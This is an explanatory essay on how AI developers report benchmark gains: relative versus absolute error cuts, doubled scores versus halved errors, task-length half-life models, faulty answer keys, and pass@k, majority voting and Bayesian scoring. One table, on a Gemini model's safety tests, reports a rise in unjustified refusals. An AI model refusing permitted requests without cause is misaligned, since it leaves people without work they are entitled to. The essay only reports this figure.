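OpenAI measured the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 improvements on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reasonably uses such prompts to study the cases that annoy people most, but choosing them affects the arithmetic in two ways.

Test sets built from known failures raise the base rate, because they contain more hard questions than ordinary traffic does. A 33% fall that removes many errors on such a set might remove few in everyday use. These sets can also favour the newer model. For example, an old and a new model of equal quality might each answer 100 of the same 1,000 prompts badly, with 50 of those prompts in common. A tester who collects the old model's 100 failures and tries the new model on them will count 50 bad responses, and could report 50% fewer errors. Running the old model again makes the comparison fairer, because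 some of its failures were bad luck. If it now gets 30 of the 100 right, the count is 50 against 70, and the new model still appears to make 29% fewer errors.

How much this affects OpenAI's figures is unclear, because the company says the flagged conversations came from "our prior models" without naming them. The distortion could be large if they came mostly from the model in the comparison, or negligible if they came from much older models.

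OpenAI's announcement of the default ChatGPT model of May 2026 gave two relative reductions in false claims without a base rate for either. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) charts the absolute levels but warns that they "do not reflect production prevalence" because OpenAI picked prompts on which models were likely to fail.

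The effect of a 52.5% cut depends heavily on the missing base. If 20% of the old model's claims were false, the new one makes 105 fewer false claims per 1,000, but if 2% were false, it makes only about 10 fewer. Some writers have supplied their own base. MindStudio, a software vendor, wrote in its blog post *GPT-5.5 Instant Cuts Hallucination Rates by 50%+* that hallucinations dropped "from ~20% to ~3%", which would be an 85% cut. A 52.5% cut from 20% leaves 9.5%, about three times the post's figure.

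News reports tend to repeat such figures unchanged. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant had reduced hallucinations by 26.8% on high-stakes questions with web access and by 22.5% in a test based on user feedback, again without giving the underlying rates. It also reported a 19.7% improvement in "reliability" when the model answered from its own knowledge, which could mean either that errors fell or that correct answers rose by about a fifth.

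### Points without a starting level

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a short public report on the model, makes the opposite omission. It gives the results of automated safety tests only as percentage-point differences from the previous version, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Test | Change | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text responses | −0.4 points | Better |
| Safety across languages | +5.4 points | Worse |
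| Safety of responses to images | 0.0 points | Unchanged |
| Tone | +0.2 points | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 points | Worse |

For every test except tone, a lower number is better, so the 5.4-point increase on multilingual safety is a deterioration. Google writes that performance in languages other than English "regressed slightly". If the rate of unsafe responses rose from 30% to 35.4%, an increase of 18%, "slightly" is defensible. If it rose from 2% to 7.4%, unsafe responses became almost four times as common. Readers can't recover the level from earlier reports either, because Google warns that it has since changed the tests and that the results are not directly comparable.

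Google adds that its staff reviewed the flagged responses and found the losses to be "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. This is relevant, but it would carry more weight if Google had given counts. False positives that affected both versions equally would cancel out when Google subtracted one rate from the other. They can explain a rise of 5.4 points only if the new model produced more of them than the old one, or if chance played a large part, which is hard to judge because Google published no margin of error.

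### When relative figures are the better choice

A relative figure can be more useful than an absolute one if it stays the same across settings. Doctors often assume that a drug which prevents a quarter of heart attacks in a trial will prevent about a quarter among their own patients, whether they are at high or low risk. Similarly, if a new model removes 60% of errors on every kind of question, a law firm that sees 100 errors a week can expect 40, and a travel agency that sees 10 can expect four. Neither could work this out from a difference in points measured on someone else's prompts.

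Developers can test whether relative reductions carry over, and OpenAI has published some evidence. In August 2026 it compared two new versions of ChatGPT's models, Sol and Luna, with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, flagged failures and high-stakes questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol reduced factual errors by roughly 60% on all three. Luna reduced them by over 60% on the high-stakes questions but only about 30% on the other two. Even Sol's result covers only prompts that OpenAI had selected for difficulty, and GPT-5.2's figure clearly did not carry over, since it was 31% with search but 5.5% without.

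Relative figures also track total harm when usage stays the same. If people ask a model 100 million questions a day and the share of responses containing a harmful error falls from 1% to 0.5%, users get 500,000 fewer such errors daily. "Half as many" describes that drop better than "half a percentage point", which makes it sound trivial. But if the better model attracts twice as many questions, the number of harmful errors returns to its original level, and it could go higher if people stop checking the answers.

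### What a complete claim contains

Besides the two error rates, readers need to know whether they are per claim or per response, which errors count, how the tester chose the prompts, and whether the model could search the web. A comparison of per-response rates should also include the average number of claims per response. A sentence about GPT-5 could cover most of this: "On typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing, 4.8% of GPT-5 thinking's responses contained a major factual error, as judged by an AI grader, against 22.0% of o3's." It would still need the number of prompts and a margin of error.

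Which wording readers understand best is a separate question, and medical researchers have not settled it. Gigerenzer (2011) pointed out in *What are natural frequencies?* that a review that year concluded that people understood natural frequencies (counts of cases, such as three women in 1,000) better than probabilities. Another article from the same year found that they were "not the best format" for communicating the benefits and harms of treatment. That dispute is over counts and percentages, so resolving it would not determine whether a developer should put "50% fewer errors" in a headline.

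Researchers could cheaply test whether relative figures mislead readers by giving one group the old and new error rates, a second group the relative fall, and a third group both. Half of each group would read about errors falling from 20% to 10%, and the other half about a fall from 2% to 1%. Everyone would then estimate how many errors to expect in 1,000 responses from the new model and say whether they would still check its work. Readers given only "50% fewer" would have to guess, so the informative comparison is between the group given only the error rates and the group given both. If the group given both expects fewer errors, the relative figure is distorting readers' estimates even when they can see the actual rates, and developers should leave it out of the headline.

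## Halved errors and doubled scores

A writer can calculate relative change from either successes or failures, and the choice can greatly alter the size of the claim. Suppose two models each gain five percentage points on a test. A model that goes from 5% to 10% has doubled its score, but it makes only 5.3% fewer errors. If the other goes from 90% to 95%, it has halved its errors with a score only 5.6% higher.

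If a model's score rises from p to q, written as fractions, the score grows by a factor of q/p and the error rate shrinks by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − q). The score factor is larger when the two scores add up to less than 100%, and the error factor is larger when they add up to more. A developer can therefore announce doubled scores while a test is hard and halved errors once it is easy, and both figures will be accurate. The odds of a correct answer grow by the product of the two factors, which is a larger multiplier than either one alone.

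Calling a score "doubled" also treats zero as the natural floor. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%, so a model that rises from 30% to 60% has far more than doubled what it knows. *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* suggests dividing each model's error rate by that of a simple baseline. This shows how much each model improves on the baseline, but not whether one model is twice as good as the other, because dividing both error rates by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

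### A doubled score in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and reported that it scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5. The test has 70 tasks drawn from scientists' own work, such as simulations, data analyses and proofs, according to release notes from Terminal-Bench, the project behind it. Zeeb (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, wrote that the score had "more than doubled" and that the doubling "survives any reasonable error bar".

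The score rose by a factor of 2.1, errors fell 37% (from 75.3% to 47.4%), and the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.4. But the standard errors that Zeeb gives, 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, are too large to establish that the score doubled. With a standard error of 3.5 points for the older model and 4.5 for the newer one, the 95% interval for the ratio of the scores runs from about 1.5 to 2.9. Fable 5.1 is clearly better at these tasks, but the data are also consistent with its score being only 1.5 times as high.

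The multiplier also depends on the source of the figures. In the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page, both models ran in the same software at maximum effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compared Anthropic's own figure for the new model with the leaderboard's figure for the old one.

| Source of the two scores | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Score | Errors | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
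| Anthropic | 24.7% | 52.6% | 2.1 times | 37% fewer | 3.4 times |
| Public leaderboard | 21.4% | 40.0% | 1.9 times | 24% fewer | 2.4 times |
| OpenAI's table | 21.4% | 52.6% | 2.5 times | 40% fewer | 4.1 times |

The leaderboard gives margins of ±2.8 and ±3.4 points, which are single standard errors. They match the simple formula for 210 independent results, but the test has only 70 tasks, each attempted three times. If all three attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the standard error for Fable 5.1 would be 5.9 points.

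The starting score was low because Terminal-Bench's reviewers chose tasks that were difficult for the newest models. The best model in the first release solved 30%. If the reviewers had added 70 tasks that both Fable models always solve, Anthropic's scores would have been 62.4% and 76.3%, only a 1.2-fold rise, though errors would still have fallen by 37%. If they had instead added 70 tasks that neither model could solve, the score would still have risen 2.1-fold, but errors would have fallen by only 16%.

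The multiplier was smaller on every other test in Anthropic's table. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the score rose from 42.0% to 55.8%, a factor of 1.3.

When scores are close to 100%, a few questions can produce a large percentage drop in errors. OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 87.8% for Fable 5.1. A writer could accurately say that Astra made 80% fewer errors. But that tier has only 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The scores match 40 and 36 correct answers on the 41 private problems, or one error for Astra and five for Fable. Even if the models disagreed on only four problems, and Astra got all four right, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in eight between two equally good models.

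### Why halving errors can double the work

The best case for counting errors comes from long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then p^n, as it was for a response with n claims. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest feasible task:

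n = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of feasible work, though the score per step rises by only half a percentage point. This is nearly exact when errors are rare, because ln(p), where p is the reliability per step, is then nearly equal to minus the error rate.

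*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If reliability per step rises from 98% to 99%, 99.5% and 99.75%, each gain is half the size of the one before, but the feasible length roughly doubles each time, from 34 steps to 69, 138 and 277.

But halving the error rate per step need not double the success rate on a task of fixed length. On a 100-step task, the same change from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 61%. For someone who asks a model single, unconnected questions, errors don't compound. Benchmarks also usually count failures on whole tasks, not errors per step, so the argument supports "half the errors" as a measure of progress only if each benchmark task is like a step in a longer chain.

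### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether real agents behave this way. He used results from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and estimated how long each would take a human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to its time horizon at 50% success. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

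Ord's model predicts that an agent should manage 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR had estimated task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The second figure is about a quarter of the first instead of the predicted third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He drew his curve over the results of six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not formally test the fit, and he warned that the pattern might not hold for other tasks.

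Human results did not fit this pattern. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve combined people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which has a second parameter, k, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task. A k of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower k means it falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37.

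This matters most for reliable work. If an agent's half-life is 10 hours, the constant-rate model predicts 99% success on tasks of up to nine minutes. With k at 0.6, the limit is about 30 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% limit about 20 times higher, so Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain". The value of halving errors is just as uncertain. With k at 0.6, halving a small error rate on tasks of a given length would more than triple the feasible task length.

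But a falling curve across many tasks does not show that risk falls within any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. After an hour, nearly every attempt at the riskier tasks has failed, so the average risk among the attempts still running is about 1%, although no task became safer. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that none of the types of curve fitted to METR's data can rule out rising risk within tasks, and that a Weibull k below 1 is also compatible with constant risk. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant risk, the usual fit gave a k of 0.53.

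The constant rate could therefore still be true of individual tasks. Zhao looked for better evidence in repeated attempts at the same task and found no sign that risk declines. For some leading models, the risk appeared to rise. That result assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

### Clustered errors and repaired ones

Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the shorter length, but in only 573 of 800 at the longer one. Squaring the 24-step success rate of 87% predicts that about 76% of the longer attempts would be right to the end, but going by Zhao's figures, at most 22% were. Most of the extra errors in the first 24 steps came from the longer lists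 of numbers in the prompt. The tasks were artificial and the models small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents, but the results show that one can't safely predict success on long tasks from success on short ones.

Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and told them at each turn which number to add. They altered the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem, so it may matter less for current systems.

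Agents also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In an analysis Zhao cites, the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Suppose an agent scores 90% because it can do nine kinds of step perfectly and a tenth kind not at all. It can finish a job of any length unless the job includes the tenth kind. Halving its error rate would let it do new kinds of job, but would not affect the length of the jobs it could already do.

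The link is even weaker when agents notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs half of them, only 0.5% of steps ruin the task, and it can manage 138 steps instead of 69. A successor that makes half as many errors but repairs none would also manage 138, so the user would gain nothing even though a test of single steps would show errors halved.

### Wrong answer keys

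When a test's answer key is wrong, a model loses the mark for a correct answer, and improving the model won't remove that error. Suppose 20 of 200 questions have wrong keys. An old model answers those 20 correctly but is marked wrong, and it gets 20 other questions wrong, so it scores 80%. A new model loses the same 20 marks but gets only 10 other questions wrong, so it scores 85%. Its real errors have halved, but its published error rate has fallen by only a quarter, from 20% to 15%. A model that answered every question correctly would score 90%. A higher score means the model matched some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

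Faulty questions are common on some difficult tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. They traced 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no marks for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

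On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the physicists found faults in 86 of 202 questions, or 43%. The true share could be higher, because they checked only the 98 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing the faulty questions raised Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.0% to 64.9%. Sol made 11% fewer errors than Gemini before the correction and 39% fewer after it.

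The corrected comparison may favour Sol, because a question with a faulty answer key stayed in the test if Sol's answer happened to match the key, but could be removed if only Gemini's did. Sol also had tools on this test and Gemini did not. A fairer audit would check a random sample of questions, including those the models got right.

Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older tests reappear in newer ones built from them. Such errors can change models' rankings as well as the gaps between their scores. In an example from Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks*, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised the test.

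### Log-odds

Odds change by the same factor whether one counts successes or failures. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore form a scale that is symmetric around 0, the value for a score of 50%. A score of 90% gives +2.20 and one of 10% gives −2.20. Moving from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, as does moving from 5% to 10%.

Under one model of long tasks, odds also have a practical meaning. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each attempt as a contest between agent and task, much as Elo ratings treat a chess game, rather than assuming Ord's constant rate. In the simplest version, an agent with a half-life of h has odds of h/t on a task of length t, so an agent with twice the odds can do tasks twice as long at the same success rate. The 80% limit is then a quarter of the 50% limit, which is very close to METR's 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

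The two models give similar results for scores near the top of a test but different results for lower scores. The table shows how much the feasible length would grow under each model if every task on the test were equally long.

| Change in score | Constant failure rate | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 24.7% to 52.6% (Anthropic) | 2.2 times | 3.4 times |
| 21.4% to 40.0% (leaderboard) | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

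Log-odds leave out the facts most useful to someone deciding whether to use a model, such as how many more tasks it will finish and whether its work needs checking. Doubling the odds raises a score from 5% to 9.5%, from 50% to 66.7%, or from 95% to 97.4%. The user gets about 5, 17 or 2 more finished tasks per hundred, respectively. Only the model at 97.4% might be reliable enough to leave unchecked, depending on how much harm a failure would do.

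Log-odds also can't give a finite comparison when a score is 0% or 100%. OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the improvement in odds infinite. Like the other measures, log-odds depend on the mix of questions. Adding 70 easy tasks to Terminal-Bench-Science would cut the increase in odds from a factor of 3.4 to 1.9.

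### Evidence for a doubling

A claim of doubling needs a unit, and the evidence depends on which unit the writer has in mind.

The claim "completes twice as many tasks" requires that the tasks tested be a fair sample of the reader's own and that the ratio be clearly near 2. Given Anthropic's standard errors, Fable 5.1 would have needed to score about 67% for the whole 95% interval for the ratio to lie above 2. With the actual results, a writer could still say that the score "roughly doubled, from 24.7% to 52.6%" and give the ratio's range of 1.5 to 2.9.

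Supporting the claim that a model "makes half the errors" requires a checked answer key and many more questions than most difficult tests have. If scores rise from 90% to 95% on 200 questions, errors fall from 20 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 76% fewer errors to 4% more. With the same scores on 2,000 questions, the interval runs from 60% fewer errors to 37% fewer.

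The claim that a model "can do tasks twice as long" as another requires tests at several lengths, with repeated attempts and the same settings for both models. The tester should choose the success rate in advance, because a doubling at 50% does not guarantee one at 99%. Zhao also recommends running short and long versions of the same task and recording whether each attempt is still correct at a fixed point. If the longer version has already produced more errors by that point, success on short tasks will overstate what the model can do on long ones.

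## One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

A language model's output is partly random, so a model that fails a task may succeed if it tries again. A tester who runs each task several times can count it as solved if any attempt succeeds, if most do, or only if all do. These rules can produce very different scores for the same model, so a comparison means little if the scores were calculated under different rules.

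### Pass@k and the Codex paper

In 2021 OpenAI tested Codex, a model trained to write computer programs, on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each problem describes a short function, and the test software runs an average of 7.7 checks on the model's code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100.

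Both figures are values of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Kulal and colleagues used the measure in 2019, and Chen and colleagues later contributed a better way to estimate it. Running each task just twice and checking whether either attempt succeeds gives an estimate of pass@2 that depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c that were correct, and calculated how often a random selection of k of those attempts would include at least one success.

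There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Suppose a model makes five attempts and two are correct. There are 10 possible pairs of attempts, and 3 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

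The shortcut of calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed success rate, gives too low a figure on average. For example, if a model's true success rate is 50%, its pass@2 is 75%. Over many sets of five attempts, the shortcut averages 70%, while the formula averages 75%.

The formula also requires n separate attempts. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a version that sets n to the number of unit tests run on a single attempt, and c to the number it passed. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, though neither has finished its task. In a simulation with invented agents, this mistake produced scores of 96% to 98% where the correct figures were 0% to 12%. The simulation shows how large the error can be, but not how many published scores contain it. Jiang and colleagues propose a replacement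 called "reliability@k", but that name is also misleading. The метric is still the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so an unreliable agent can score well on it.

How much extra attempts help depends on the task. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single attempt succeeded 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. With 100 independent attempts, success is almost certain on the first two and has a 39% chance on the third. The average for the three rises from 36% to 80%. If a single attempt had a 36% chance on each problem, the average would rise to nearly 100%.

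### Choosing one answer from many

A programmer who receives 100 programs still has to find a good one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a model would get if an "oracle" that knew the tests picked the best of its k attempts. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the oracle picked the best of 100. When the researchers instead submitted the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, Codex-S solved 44.5%, a gain of 6.8 points compared with the oracle's 39.8.

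In this approach, which testers call best-of-k, the model makes k attempts and a selector picks one to submit. The selector can be a second model, a set of tests or a simple rule such as majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Majority voting suits questions with a short answer, such as a number, but not long programs, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

The strictest way to count is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one problem with c successes in n attempts, it is estimated as C(c, k)/C(n, k). In the example with two successes in five attempts, one of the 10 possible pairs of attempts contains two successes, so pass^2 is 10%, compared with a pass@2 of 70%.

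The table applies each rule to a question with two possible answers. The model is right 60% of the time in one column and 40% in the other, and every attempt is independent.

| Rule | Right 60% of the time | Right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 40% |
| At least one of five correct (pass@5) | 99% | 92% |
| Most common of five answers (majority voting) | 68% | 32% |
| All five correct (pass^5) | 8% | 1% |

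Majority voting makes the answer the model gives most often more likely to be the final one. With 64 votes instead of five, a 60% chance of being correct on each attempt becomes about 95%, and a 40% chance becomes about 5%. If there are many possible answers and the wrong votes are spread among them, the correct answer can win with far less than half the votes.

The table has no row for best-of-five because its score depends on the selector. A perfect selector would reach the pass@5 figure, and one that chose at random would do no better than a single attempt. The worst possible selector would submit a wrong answer whenever it had one, reducing the score to pass^5.

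### Four attempts on SRE-Bench

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave one-attempt and four-attempt scores on SRE-Bench. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled file, without the source code. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues built the test's 262 compiled files from 19 programs written for the purpose (*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, 2026). Each file comes with six tasks, and a model solves the file only if it completes all six. In the runs that OpenAI quoted, the models made four attempts at each file, without cyber safeguards or a spending limit.

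OpenAI published the scores in the first two rows of this table. The third row follows from those scores and from counts that Spence and colleagues give.

| Files solved | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% | 32 points |
| In at least one of four | 99.2% | 68.7% | 31 points |
| In all four | 73% | 18% to 52% | 21 to 55 points |

Sol left 82 files unsolved after four attempts at each. If every file were equally hard for Sol and its attempts were independent, it would fail all four attempts on a given file with probability 0.441^4, or about 4%, and would leave about 10 files unsolved. Sol's failures are concentrated on the same files. On the 180 files it solved at least once, about 81% of its attempts succeeded.

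The *SRE Bench* page from Vals AI, a testing firm, suggests which files those are. The firm ran Sol once per file in a more restricted set-up. Sol solved 66% of the files that implement network protocols and 44% of those that handle file formats, but only 8% of the malware. It solved none of the 64 files built from games, though it completed an average of 3.5 of the six tasks per file. Further attempts would add little if Sol failed the same one or two tasks every time.

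Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would widen the gap from 32 points to 43, even though both scores are accurate. The opposite mismatch, Astra's one-attempt 88.0% against Sol's four-attempt 68.7%, would reduce it to 19. OpenAI paired the figures correctly, and its table of results lists only one-attempt scores.

Astra solved 191 files, or 73%, on all four attempts. Its score of 99.2% means that it solved 260 files at least once and failed two every time. Spence and colleagues report that 69 files had both successes and failures, which leaves 191 with no failures. They also report that 126 of its 1,048 attempts failed, a success rate of 88%. If the files were equally difficult and the attempts independent, we would expect Astra to solve 0.88^4, or 60%, of them every time. When failures cluster on the same tasks, the simple formulas overstate pass@k and understate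 pass^k.

For Sol, the published figures give only a range for the number of files solved on every attempt. They imply about 586 successes across the 180 files that Sol solved at least once, which leaves 134 failures on those files. Each file with mixed results accounts for one to three of these failures, so there were between 45 and 134 such files. Sol therefore solved between 46 and 135 files every time.

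Four-attempt scores can also hide a difference between strong models. Claude Opus 5.5, tested in Anthropic's own software, solved 82.1% of the files in one attempt and 98.1% within four. Astra's lead over it shrinks from 5.9 points with one attempt to 1.1 points, or three files, with four. Because that gap is so small and the files come from only 19 programs, the four-attempt scores are weak evidence of which model is better at reverse engineering.

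The 99.2% figure also doesn't mean that someone using Astra would end up with a correct analysis that often, because a private grader checked all four attempts and the user would have to choose among them without it. Spence and colleagues call this an open question, because their runs did not test any method of choosing.

### A majority of 64 answers

Developers had argued over mismatched counting rules before. In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. For xAI's models, the chart showed scores based on the most common of 64 answers, but for OpenAI's o3-mini-high it showed only a one-attempt score. OpenAI employees objected that the chart omitted their model's majority-vote score and that Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high on single attempts. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI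 had published similarly misleading charts, though those charts compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

Some developers now define their terms. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a note on how it tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labels its scores "single attempt" unless it says otherwise. This rules out majority voting and "parallel test-time compute" (running several lines of work at once and combining them). On smaller benchmarks, Google averages several trials, which makes a score steadier but doesn't inflate it. A model that is right 60% of the time would still average about 60% over 64 trials, whereas majority voting could raise its score to 95%.

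Google's definition covers only its own results. Google ran some competing models on certain benchmarks, but by default it used the scores their developers had reported, which may follow other rules. Readers still have to check whether a "single attempt" label above a table applies to every column.

### When more attempts reverse the ranking

The number of attempts can decide which of two models scores higher. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this effect to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common method of training models to reason. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

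The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained "base" models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Training raises the rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to zero.

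| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had not given them new kinds of reasoning. They wanted to know whether a model could produce a correct answer at all, so they chose pass@k because majority voting or a selector might miss a rare one. They did not present pass@k as a measure of practical use. For someone who asks a question only once, the trained model in the table is clearly better.

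Lucky guesses seriously weaken this argument. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gives a pass@4 of 68%.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had answered 25 such problems on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On AIME the count was five out of six, with one further case too unclear to judge. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. These checks make guesswork an unlikely explanation for the whole result, though they cover few problems.

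A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), reports a training method that avoids the trade-off. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Scores rose at both one attempt and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

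This counters the pessimistic reading of Yue and colleagues, that such training must narrow what a model can do, but it is weaker evidence against their main claim. They had already found that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger teacher, so the gain at 256 attempts may come from the teacher rather than the reinforcement learning. To separate the two, researchers would have to train one group of models with the guidance alone and another with both guidance and reinforcement learning.

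### Steadier estimates from repeated runs

Pass@k is also a noisy way to rank models. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian estimate of a model's success rate instead. It starts from the assumption that every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely on each question, then updates this with the results. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate for a question is

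(c + 1)/(n + 2)

and the score is the average over all questions. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, and Hariri and colleagues advise against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap. Their intervals cover chance variation between runs but not the choice of questions.

When every model gets the same number of attempts, this Bayesian estimate always ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores, but the values can be quite different. The starting assumption has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to every file. On SRE-Bench, with four attempts per file, the formula would therefore give Astra 75% and Sol 54%, reducing the gap from 32 points to 21. With few attempts, the plain average is the better number to publish, and the Bayesian calculation is more useful for its interval.

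Hariri and colleagues ran eleven models 80 times on each of four sets of competition mathematics problems and counted how many runs each method needed before its ranking of the models settled. On the HMMT problems, the Bayesian method needed about 44 runs on average and pass@k about 70. On the BrUMO problems, the averages were 27 and 48. On two years of AIME problems, the pass@k rankings often did not settle within 80 runs.

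The comparison favours the Bayesian method because it used the Bayesian ranking after all 80 runs as the standard. Pass@k can disagree with that ranking because it is noisy and because it measures something else. For example, Yue and colleagues' base models would rank below the trained ones on average score and above them at 128 attempts, however many runs a tester did.

An average score doesn't show whether a model succeeds on the same tasks each time. Researchers at Princeton publish a leaderboard that scores AI agents separately on outcome consistency, where 1 means that repeated runs of a task always end the same way. The results below are for Google's models on a cleaned-up version of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers.

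| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 |
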